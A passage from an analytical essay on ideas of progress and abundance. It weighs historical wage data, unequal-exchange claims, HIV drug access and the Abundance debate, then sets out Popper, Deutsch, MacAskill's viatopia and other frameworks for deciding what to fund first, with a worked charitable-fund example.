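Acemoglu and Johnson's main historical case is Britain's Industrial Revolution. The economic historian Robert Allen estimated that output per worker rose by 46 percent between 1780 and 1840, while real wages rose by only 12 percent. Textile machines replaced skilled craftsmen, factory owners hired many children, and until 1824 the law banned trade unions. From 1840 to 1900, output per worker rose by 90 percent and real wages by 123 percent. Acemoglu and Johnson credit the change to industries such as the railways,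 which created new kinds of skilled work, and to unions and voting reforms, which gave workers more power.

Economic historians dispute the size and cause of the lag. Gregory Clark's wage estimates rise faster than Allen's. Allen attributes the lag mainly to a shortage of capital, since British industry needed more machines and buildings than people's savings could pay for. Population growth and wars with France also made food expensive. The case is therefore stronger evidence that wages can lag for a long time than that employers' power caused the lag.

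Wages did catch up, but the lag lasted about sixty years, so many workers spent their whole lives in it. In Simon's theory, too, the gains go to later generations.

### Do cheap resources depend on poor countries?

Kallis argues on Cato Unbound that rich countries have plenty partly because they keep other people's labour and materials cheap. He accepts that poor countries need to grow, but denies that rich countries must keep growing to help them. He writes that poor countries lose $14 through unequal exchange for every dollar of aid they receive.

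The figure comes from a method used in a 2021 article by Jason Hickel, Dylan Sullivan and Huzaifa Zoomkawala. Suppose a country sells $1 million of shirts to Europe, and a dollar buys three times as much there as in Europe. The method values the shirts at European price levels, or $3 million, and counts the $2 million difference as a loss. Hickel and his colleagues added up all such exports and estimated that rich countries gained $2.2 trillion in the latest year they studied.

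The weak point is the assumption that $3 million would be the right price. Most of what is cheap in a poor country, such as haircuts and rent, cannot be shipped. Economists usually explain those low prices by low productivity. When export workers produce little per hour, wages are low throughout the economy, so haircuts are cheap. If the shirt makers tripled their prices, most European customers would buy from another country. In 1976 Paul Samuelson argued more generally that an earlier theory of unequal exchange did not refute the case that both countries gain from trade.

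Defenders reply that wages differ much more than productivity does. A factory in Bangladesh may use the same sewing machines as one in Italy, but rich countries restrict immigration and hold most of the valuable patents and brands, so the Bangladeshi workers have little power to bargain for higher pay. This is a serious argument about wages, but it doesn't show that the whole difference in price levels is a transfer from poor to rich.

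The World Inequality Lab uses the term "structurally unequal exchange" for a flow of income that is easier to measure. Rich countries borrow cheaply and earn higher returns on what they lend and invest abroad, so about 1 percent of world output flows from poorer to richer countries each year, roughly three times as much as aid. These are actual payments, not estimates of what prices should have been. Lenders would say that higher interest covers a higher risk of default, while the lab blames the privileged position of currencies such as the dollar, along with financial regulations and credit ratings.

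Neither measure shows that copper would be scarce in rich countries without unfair trade. Copper sells for about the same price in Zambia as in Germany. A German works fewer hours to buy it mainly because Germans earn more.

### Medicines that existed but did not reach patients

Trebeck writes that the world sometimes produces enough in total, and the problem is how people share it. HIV medicines are an example. By 1996 doctors knew that a combination of three drugs could control the virus, and deaths in rich countries soon fell. But in 2000 the drugs cost at least $10,000 per patient per year, and very few of the roughly 25 million infected Africans received them.

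In 2001 the Indian manufacturer Cipla offered the combination of HIV drugs to the charity Médecins Sans Frontières for $350 per patient per year. Chemists therefore already knew how to make the drugs cheaply. But in many countries patents let their owners charge far more, and most patients and health services in Africa could not afford even $350.

Patents help pay for research, but patients who could not afford $10,000 were never going to contribute to that funding, so selling to them near the cost of production would have reduced it little. Drug companies feared that cheap pills would be resold in rich countries, or that customers there would demand the same price.

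From 2002, international funds and an American aid programme bought drugs on a large scale, and competition between generic manufacturers pushed the price below $100 a year. By 2024 about 31.6 million of the 40.8 million people with HIV were receiving treatment.

The chemistry was known by 2001, but health services still had to learn how to treat millions of people with few doctors. They found that nurses could do much of the work. Some officials had doubted that African patients would take their pills on time, but Edward Mills and colleagues reported in 2006 that 77 percent of African patients took them reliably, compared with 55 percent in North America. Health workers learned most of this by running programmes, which they could do only once somebody had paid for the drugs.

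The drugs were out of reach in 2001 mainly because of money and patents, and partly because nobody had yet worked out how to deliver them. As with the Montreal Protocol, a follower of Deutsch could call the funds and the patent agreements knowledge too. That description is less informative, because if every refusal to pay counts as ignorance of how to persuade people to pay, no shortage could be evidence against the claim that knowledge is the only bottleneck.

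### The dispute over *Abundance*

The American journalists Ezra Klein and Derek Thompson brought a related argument into politics with *Abundance* (2025). They ask, "Can we solve our problems with supply?" They blame American liberals, their own side, for rules that make it slow and expensive to build homes, railways and clean power. Unlike Andreessen in his manifesto, they want government to build and to pay for research.

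The case for building more is strongest for housing. Suppose a city has 110 families and 100 homes. Rent subsidies can change which ten families go without a home, but not how many. Klein's example is Tahanan, a block of 145 small flats for homeless people in San Francisco. Private money paid for construction, so the builders avoided many of the conditions attached to public funds. They finished in about three years at less than $400,000 a flat, much faster and more cheaply than similar public projects.

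In 2016 Auckland, New Zealand, allowed denser building on about three quarters of its residential land. The economist Ryan Greenaway-McGrevy estimated that six years later, rents for three-bedroom homes were 26 to 33 percent lower than they would have been without the reform. He compared Auckland with a mix of other cities, so the estimate depends on how closely that mix matches what would have happened in Auckland without the reform.

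Building more homes does not by itself house the poorest. If a rent falls from $2,000 to $1,400 a month, a family with a monthly income of $1,500 still can't afford it. Neither building nor redistribution can replace the other. Jacobin's *Abundance for the 99 Percent* (2025), a partly sympathetic review from the socialist left, takes a similar position, arguing that socialism and abundance require each other.

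Other critics dispute the history. The Revolving Door Project's *Key Quotations from Critical Reviews of Abundance* (2025), a collection by a group hostile to the book, quotes the economist Mike Konczal, who argues that liberals adopted elaborate procedures because courts and conservatives were hostile to public administration. Another reviewer in the collection notes that wealthy residents were pushing poorer ones out of cities long before the most burdensome building rules existed. Both points bear on who is to blame, but the rules could still be harmful now.

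The most common objection is that the book neglects power. The political scientist Henry Farrell, in *The Abundance Debate We're Not Having*, reads it as an attempt to expand what people can have instead of fighting over who gets what. Klein replied in the *New York Times* that any group may misuse power, including governments, unions and nonprofits, so there are "no safe reservoirs of power". He added that companies and unions often appear on both sides of an issue. The writer Luke Savage answers that Klein's argument treats unequal interests as equal, because corporations have far more influence than anyone else. The legal scholar Sandeep Vaheesan called the book rebranded neoliberalism. The economics blogger Noah Smith defends it, and thinks it is wrong to describe it as simply a case for deregulating private business.

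Matt Bruenig (2025) of the People's Policy Project, a left-wing think tank, finds Klein's reply hard to reconcile with the book's final chapter. The chapter approvingly quotes the historian Gary Gerstle's view that a new political order needs rich donors, think tanks and influence over the media. Bruenig thinks the movement is following this plan and may well succeed. By 2025 it had raised hundreds of millions of dollars, and 30 members of Congress had formed a caucus based on its ideas. He argues that it appeals to donors and moderate politicians because it plays down redistribution and criticism of corporations.

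Bruenig explains how talk of abundance could displace talk of distribution, but he doesn't measure whether it has. A politician who adopts a housing plan may never have intended to raise taxes, in which case the plan displaced nothing. To test for displacement, researchers would have to compare how members' votes on taxes and benefits changed after they joined the caucus with how the votes of similar legislators outside it changed over the same period.

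Klein and Thompson returned to their critics in *What We Got Right — and Wrong — in ‘Abundance’* (April 2026), an episode of The Ezra Klein Show in which they discussed the movement's successes and failures with the writer Marc Dunkelman. The movement had won some laws. In June 2025, for example, California exempted most new housing in built-up areas from environmental review. But a summary of the conversation mentions no measurable rise in housing starts. A year is a short time to judge by, because a developer may need several years to finance, design and build a block of flats after the rules change.

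## Whether open-ended progress can guide decisions

People who favour open-ended progress have good reasons not to aim for a fixed end point, but someone with a limited budget also needs to know which problem to solve first. For example, California made building easier in 2025, but it still has to decide what to build first.

### Piecemeal engineering and protopianism

The ideal comes mainly from Popper, who contrasted two kinds of reformer in *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945). A utopian engineer rebuilds everything to match a blueprint of the ideal society, while a piecemeal engineer changes one institution at a time, for example with a new tax or a new kind of insurance. The piecemeal engineer looks for "the greatest and most urgent evils" to fight rather than the greatest good to pursue.

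Popper thought that following a blueprint for a whole society made it hard to learn from mistakes. If a government changes a hundred things at once and people go hungry, nobody can tell which change was to blame. A blueprint also takes so long to carry out that the rulers must ignore many complaints, including those that would have revealed their mistakes. By the time they finish, people may no longer want the society the rulers set out to build. Even people with very different ideals can usually agree that a famine or an epidemic is bad.

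The American technology writer Kevin Kelly, who helped launch *Wired* magazine, called a similar outlook "protopia". In *The Technium*, Kelly (2014) calls himself a protopian rather than a utopian because he expects each year to be only slightly better than the last. He adds in *Slouching towards Protopia* that a protopia contains "as many new problems as new benefits", which makes it hard to imagine in advance. Kelly is mostly predicting where technology will take people, while Popper was advising reformers how to choose. Critics of protopianism usually have Popper's advice in mind.

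### Deutsch on sustainability

Deutsch builds on Popper in *The Beginning of Infinity*, where he notes that "sustain" can mean either giving people what they need or keeping things as they are. He thinks the two often conflict. A farming village whose methods stay the same for five hundred years is sustainable in the second sense, even if half its children die young.

He argues that a society cannot make itself safe by standing still, because it will meet unforeseen problems without the knowledge to solve them. Rationing has the same weakness. If a country with 100 tonnes of copper cuts its use from 2 tonnes a year to 1, the copper lasts 100 years instead of 50, but without new knowledge it still runs out.

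His example is europium, a rare metal that made the red in early colour televisions. Someone told him that the world had enough for only a few hundred million more sets. Manufacturers later replaced picture tubes with flat screens, largely because people wanted thinner and lighter televisions, and europium did not run out. A plan made when colour television was new would have rationed europium for a product that people later abandoned.

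Deutsch's argument works against freezing knowledge, but few environmentalists want to do that. The United Nations commission that popularised "sustainable development" in 1987 defined it as meeting present needs without stopping later generations from meeting theirs, which is close to Deutsch's first meaning. Daly wanted population and the quantity of physical goods to hold steady while knowledge kept growing.

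Instead of sustainability, Deutsch recommends creating knowledge and wealth quickly and protecting the means of correcting errors, such as free criticism, science and elections that can remove a bad government. He suggests this protection might be the basis of all other moral rules. On climate change, he complains that people talk far more about forcing emissions down than about lowering the temperature or living well at a higher one.

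His rule is better at excluding options than at ranking them. Take the government that could afford only one of three projects: a copper recycling plant, a mine beside a river, or research into aluminium cables. The rule counts against the mine if it would ruin the river for good, since nobody could then correct the mistake. The rule does not help the government choose between the plant and the research, because neither would stop anyone from changing course later.

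### Many large problems at once

The most developed recent criticism comes from the Scottish philosopher William MacAskill. In *Viatopia* (2026), an essay for Forethought, the research organisation where he works, he grants that protopianism has much in its favour. But he expects superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than the best humans in every field, to bring many huge problems at once. He thinks people who only fix the most urgent problems will have no way to choose among them. For example, they would have no way to decide whether to speed up AI to cure diseases sooner or slow it down to gain time for wiser decisions and better security. He worries that protopians would take short-term gains that make the long run worse.

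Protopianism works best when problems arrive slowly and people can undo their mistakes. Suppose a government can deal with only one of two threats. An epidemic will kill 10,000 people this year, and a laboratory accident has a 1 percent chance of killing 10 million. The epidemic is more urgent in the ordinary sense, because people are already ill. But the risk of the accident amounts to 100,000 deaths on average, and nobody could learn from the accident in time to prevent them. In *Will MacAskill on why AI character matters even more than you think*, Wiblin (2026) complains that people who fix obvious problems one at a time risk missing threats to humanity's existence.

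*What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?* (MacAskill, 2026) compares protopianism to hill-climbing, in which a computer program takes any small step that improves on its current position. The program will reach the top of the nearest hill, but never a higher mountain that it could reach only by first going down into a valley. Popper could answer that reformers can't see far ahead, that people who claimed to see a much better society ahead have often been wrong, and that other people have to live through the worse conditions in between.

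MacAskill does not want a utopia either, since he expects later generations to find any ideal designed today abhorrent. He proposes aiming for "viatopia", a society that is on track for a near-best future even though nobody knows what that future looks like. He compares this to adventurers lost in the wilderness, who may not know where they should end up but know to move to higher ground and look around. His proposal is closer to protopianism than he suggests, because the adventurers also start with a local step, climbing the nearest hill.

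The footnotes define a viatopia more exactly, as a society whose expected value is at least half that of a guaranteed "best feasible outcome", meaning a future better than 99.99 percent of those that could happen. Suppose such a future is worth 100. A society with a 60 percent chance of a future worth 90 and a 40 percent chance of a worthless one has an expected value of 54, so it qualifies. A society certain to get a future worth 40 does not. Someone could therefore use the definition to rank any two societies, but only if they knew the value and odds of each society's possible futures. It also seems strange to call a society on track when it has a 40 percent chance of a worthless future.

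In practice, MacAskill relies on a provisional list of things that would help a society whatever its aims, including material abundance, scientific knowledge, the ability to avoid war, and a very low risk of catastrophe. He adapted the idea from the American philosopher John Rawls, who described goods, such as health and freedom, that rational people want whatever else they want. MacAskill also wants people to keep many possible futures open and to reflect on their values.

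The list does not settle whether to speed up or slow down AI, the choice MacAskill used against protopianism. Speeding up might bring abundance and scientific knowledge sooner, while slowing down might lower the risk of catastrophe, and the list includes all three goals without weighting them. MacAskill's own answer depends on forecasts. In an interview published by the careers charity 80,000 Hours, he favours slowing down when AI systems begin to do much of the research on their successors. He opposes halting the training of new models before then, partly because less careful companies would catch up. A protopian who accepted the same forecasts could reach the same conclusion.

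Readers of the essay raised other doubts. David Mathers asked why people who are bad at describing utopia should be any better at describing viatopia. Wei Dai pointed out that MacAskill wants better arguments to win out over time, but that people disagree strongly about which arguments are better. MacAskill can fairly reply that it is easier to name conditions that help people change their minds than to know what they will end up believing. According to *Summary of William MacAskill's "Better Futures"*, he thinks the strongest argument against his approach is that nobody knows how much people can do to make a good future better.

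### Rowing and steering

In *Rowing, Steering, Anchoring, Equity, Mutiny*, a post on his blog Cold Takes, Karnofsky separates kinds of improvement by comparing the world to a ship. Rowers speed it up by advancing science, technology and economic growth. Steerers try to anticipate what lies ahead, such as climate change, and move the ship towards a better destination. Other people want to hold it in place, treat the passengers more fairly, or replace the people in charge.

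Simon and Deutsch mostly make a case for speeding up progress, which Karnofsky calls "rowing". If they are right that knowledge creates resources, we need never run out of them, but that doesn't tell us what direction progress should take. Karnofsky thinks the case for rowing is good but mysterious. Someone living 2,000 years ago could not easily have predicted whether more wealth and technology would make life better. They have done so for most people over the past two centuries, and he expects that to continue for at least a few decades. He is much less confident about what would happen if progress suddenly became far faster.

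Steering has a worse record. Karnofsky cites historical Communism as an embarrassing example and says people have struggled to find cases in which anyone successfully anticipated and changed a development more than 10 or 20 years away. The Montreal Protocol comes close, because chemists warned about CFCs in 1974 and most of the harm they predicted lay decades ahead. But when governments agreed to act, they were responding to ozone damage that scientists could already measure, as well as to a forecast.

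Despite this record, Karnofsky is optimistic about steering now, because he thinks climate change and advanced AI are easier to see coming than earlier turning points were. His main disagreement with Popper and Deutsch is over how well people can forecast. If he is right, governments should speed up some technologies and delay others until they are safer, but if he is wrong, that policy will delay useful inventions to avoid dangers that never arise.

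Karnofsky's five categories help explain why well-meaning people misunderstand one another, but they do not show how to divide a budget. He leaves open which of the five matters most, since that depends on where the world is heading.

### What would count as better

A more basic complaint is that people who call for progress rarely say how to measure it. If a protopia contains as many new problems as new benefits, counting them cannot show that life has improved, so somebody has to judge how much each one matters.

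Refrigerators show how difficult it can be to judge whether a series of changes is an improvement overall. In the 1920s many contained poisonous gases, and leaks killed whole families. Chemists replaced the gases with CFCs, which were safe in kitchens but destroyed ozone, and some of the later substitutes warmed the climate. Each change solved the previous problem, but evaluating them together requires comparing poisonings in kitchens with skin cancers around the world, and both with a small amount of warming.

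The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Progress* entry raises the same worry, that an idea of progress with many changing goals is "potentially empty". The pragmatist philosopher Philip Kitcher has tried to give the idea content by distinguishing between "progress from" a problem and "progress to" a goal. A doctor can see that a patient's fever has gone without having a theory of perfect health. Similarly, people can tell that abolishing slavery was progress without knowing what a perfect society would be like.

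Kitcher also suggests how to find out which problems are real. Some person or group must resent the situation, and everyone a change would affect must then discuss it with full information and sympathy for one another. A solution is justified if all of them would accept it. Applied to the copper mine, this would include the people downstream, whom market prices leave out. But nobody has ever held such a conversation, and people who will be born in 2100 cannot take part. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the American philosopher Elizabeth Anderson doubts that good arguments alone would be enough, because powerful people often fail to see the harm they do. She thinks protest movements, such as the British campaign against slavery, were needed to make them see it.

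The German philosopher Rahel Jaeggi defines progress by how a society changes, not by the state it reaches. In *Progress and Regression*, she argues that a society progresses when it learns from its problems and regresses when it shuts out experience. Michael Fuerstein, an American philosopher, objected in a 2025 article in the journal *Analyse und Kritik* that this standard cannot work alone. People who want to expel immigrants could say they have learned from experience that immigration failed. Fuerstein thinks they are wrong, but he can only explain why by appealing to facts about immigration and beliefs about how people should treat one another. So deciding what counts as learning already requires a standard of what is true and good.

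Fuerstein prefers the approach of John Dewey, the American pragmatist. For Dewey, a society improves when people become more satisfied with it after reflecting with good information and equal concern for everyone. This standard makes it possible to measure progress without specifying an end point. Its drawback, as Fuerstein admits, is that it relies on liberal values such as equality and personal freedom. Anyone who uses it to judge changes within a country can also use it to rank countries, which Jaeggi had hoped to avoid.

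The economist Amartya Sen argued in *The Idea of Justice* (2009) that people can compare two options without knowing the best one, just as they can compare the heights of Kilimanjaro and Denali without knowing that Everest is the highest mountain. Critics of protopianism are therefore wrong if they think a ranking requires a final goal. But Sen's comparison works because people agree on how to measure height. If one climber cared about height and another about the view, they might never agree on which mountain was better, and telling them about Everest would not help.

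### Three policies from one thesis

The claim that resources are effectively infinite does little by itself to settle which policy to choose, and Simon, Deutsch and Daly connected it to different ones. Simon argued for free markets because he thought people in a free society were more likely to find solutions to shortages. Deutsch, in his article with Tupy, argued for creating knowledge faster. Daly did not accept that resources are unlimited, but in the review that McDonagh reprints, he argued that anyone who does should want governments to cap resource use, because a cap would speed up invention.

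Daly also thought that recent technology had made people use resources more intensively, and that a limit would make inventors try to get more from each unit instead. Scrubbers give his view some support, because inventors made them remove more sulphur once the law rewarded it. McDonagh accepts that scarcity spurs economic growth but calls it absurd to create scarcity on purpose.

Whether a cap is worthwhile depends on how much sooner it brings the invention. Suppose a limit on new copper costs buyers $10 million a year for ten years, and engineers then produce a cable that saves $15 million a year. If they would otherwise have taken twenty years, the country gains ten extra years of savings, worth $150 million, at a cost of $100 million. If they would have produced it after fifteen years anyway, the country gains only $75 million and the cap was a mistake. Simon and Daly could both believe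 that the cable was certain to come and still disagree about the cap.

If mining the copper poisons a river, the cap can be worthwhile even if it prompts no invention. A supporter of free markets could reply that a tax on the poison would reduce the pollution more cheaply, since the owner of a clean mine could dig as much as before. An endless supply of resources would not resolve that dispute, which is about how to deal with pollution.

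Daly and Simon also disagreed about what a society should aim for. Daly wanted the most lives over all time, each at a standard sufficient for a good life. He thought ten billion people were better than two billion, as long as they were not all alive at once. He accused Simon of wanting to maximise both the present population and consumption per person. McDonagh answers that Simon had no target for population and left the decision to each family. So Daly had a measure of success, although nobody could calculate it, while Simon trusted people's own choices to produce a good result.

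### The ethics of known problems

Ben Chugg and Vaden Masrani, two researchers influenced by Popper and Deutsch, have argued for working on problems that people already know about. In 2020 they criticized strong longtermism, the view that the best actions today are those with the best effects on the very distant future. Hilary Greaves and MacAskill had defended this view in a paper, writing that people could often ignore an action's effects over the first hundred or even thousand years.

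Greaves and MacAskill assumed that at least a quadrillion people will live in the future and that $1 billion of grants could cut the risk of a catastrophe from AI by 0.001 percent. On those assumptions, a $10,000 donation would save the equivalent of 100,000 lives. Chugg objected that no data support the 0.001 percent. Even if the true figure were a hundred times smaller, the donation would be worth 1,000 lives, compared with two or three if it were spent on malaria nets. Assuming a large enough future population can therefore make almost any project look better than the alternatives.

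Chugg also argued that a movement that ignores the next century cannot find out when it is wrong. A charity that distributes bed nets can count malaria cases and change its methods, but one that tries to improve the year 3000 gets no such feedback. He added that nobody 1,000 years ago could have foreseen factory farming or climate change, so the most useful thing people can do for later generations is to preserve the ability to notice and correct mistakes.

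This is a good argument against false precision, but it does not remove the need for estimates. Chugg accepts that nuclear war and pandemics are worth preventing, because those threats exist now and matter even if we ignore future generations. But neither has recently killed people on the scale he wants to prevent, so he cannot measure the benefit of a particular grant. He must either rank such work by a rough guess or leave it out of the ranking.

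MacAskill's viatopia is closer to Chugg's position than strong longtermism was, since MacAskill and Chugg both want society to remain able to change its mind. One reader asked MacAskill for examples of actions that protopianism and viatopianism would recommend differently, since protopians would probably also pursue abundance, knowledge and peace. In his interview with 80,000 Hours, recorded a month later, MacAskill described a possible example, a ban on settling other star systems before 2100. The first settlers might gain resources that latecomers could never get, and people do not yet know how to govern space fairly. He calls this a "lock-out", a decision that keeps other decisions open.

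A protopian looking for today's most urgent problem would not think of settling other star systems, because nobody is suffering from it. But Deutsch's rule of protecting the correction of errors is a reason to wait if settlement would be impossible to reverse. Deutsch might still oppose a ban, because an authority strong enough to enforce one for decades could itself be hard to remove. The disagreement may therefore be about who should have that power rather than whether to think ahead.

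The Irish legal philosopher John Danaher offers a more modest version of optimism. In his 2022 article "Techno-optimism", he defined the position as the view that technology plays a key role in making good prevail over bad. He considered several objections, including that people soon get used to new comforts, that growth may be unsustainable, and that technology alone is not enough. He concluded that strong optimism is indefensible, but that people can reasonably believe they can make technology serve good ends if they work together and build the right institutions. Optimists of this kind have to act, but they still need to decide which ends are good, and so which institutions to build first.

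### A fund with three choices

Suppose a charitable fund with $100 million wants to rank cheaper solar power, carbon removal, and wider access to existing medicines as causes to support. The figures below are illustrative but plausible in size.

If the fund can save a life with existing medicines for $5,000, roughly what the best health charities spend per life saved, it will save 20,000 people. If it buys carbon removal at $500 a tonne, it will remove 200,000 tonnes. The economist Daniel Bressler estimated in 2021 that every 4,434 tonnes of carbon dioxide emitted in 2020 would cause one extra death by 2100. At that rate, removing 200,000 tonnes would save about 45 people.

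Solar research is harder to value. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that the grant will lead to a cheaper panel that prevents a billion tonnes of emissions. On average, it would prevent 100 million tonnes and save about 22,600 people, slightly more than the medicines. If the chance is 5 percent, it would save about 11,300, fewer than the medicines. The figure of 45 lives for removal assumes that the fund buys tonnes at today's price. A grant that made removal much cheaper would need the same kind of estimate as solar research.

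The table shows what supporters of each approach might advise.

| Approach | Likely advice | Does it rank all three? |
|---|---|---|
| Simon's free markets | Leave solar to private investors, who can profit from it. Markets reward the other two only if a law or a donor pays. | No |
| Deutsch's faster growth of knowledge | Pay for research on solar or removal before delivering known medicines. | Partly: medicines are probably last |
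| Popper's most urgent evils | Treat the people who are dying now. | Partly: medicines are first |
| Chugg and Masrani's known problems | Choose medicines, because the fund can measure the results. | Partly: medicines are first |
| Viatopia | Choose whatever most improves society's long-run prospects, possibly none of these. | No, without estimates of those prospects |
| Rowing, steering and equity | Solar is rowing and steering, removal is steering, and medicines are equity. | No |
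| Daly's cap | Campaign for a limit on fossil fuels, which would create customers for solar and perhaps removal. | No: he would add a fourth option |
| Kitcher's conversation | Ask everyone whom the decision affects. | Only once they have agreed |
| Expected lives saved | Solar, medicines, removal, if solar has a 10 percent chance of success. | Yes, but the order changes at 5 percent |

Only the last approach ranks all three, and it requires choosing a measure and guessing the odds. It also gives a life saved next year the same weight as one saved in 2090, and it leaves out cheaper electricity and cleaner air. Solar would rank higher for someone who valued those benefits and lower for someone who distrusted guesses about inventions.

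Popper's method is more useful here than his ranking. Suppose the fund thinks solar's chance of success is equally likely to be 20 percent or 2 percent, and a $10 million pilot would show which. Putting all $100 million into solar now would save about 24,800 people on average. Running the pilot first would leave $90 million, which the fund could put into solar if the chance is 20 percent, saving about 40,600 people on average, or into medicines if it is 2 percent, saving 18,000. The overall average is about 29,300, even if the pilot itself saves nobody, compared with 20,000 from spending everything on medicines now.

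A small trial helps only if it gives an answer in time and the fund can recover from being wrong. Both are likely for solar panels. MacAskill argues that neither may be likely with superintelligence, because the changes could come too fast for anyone to run a trial and learn from it.
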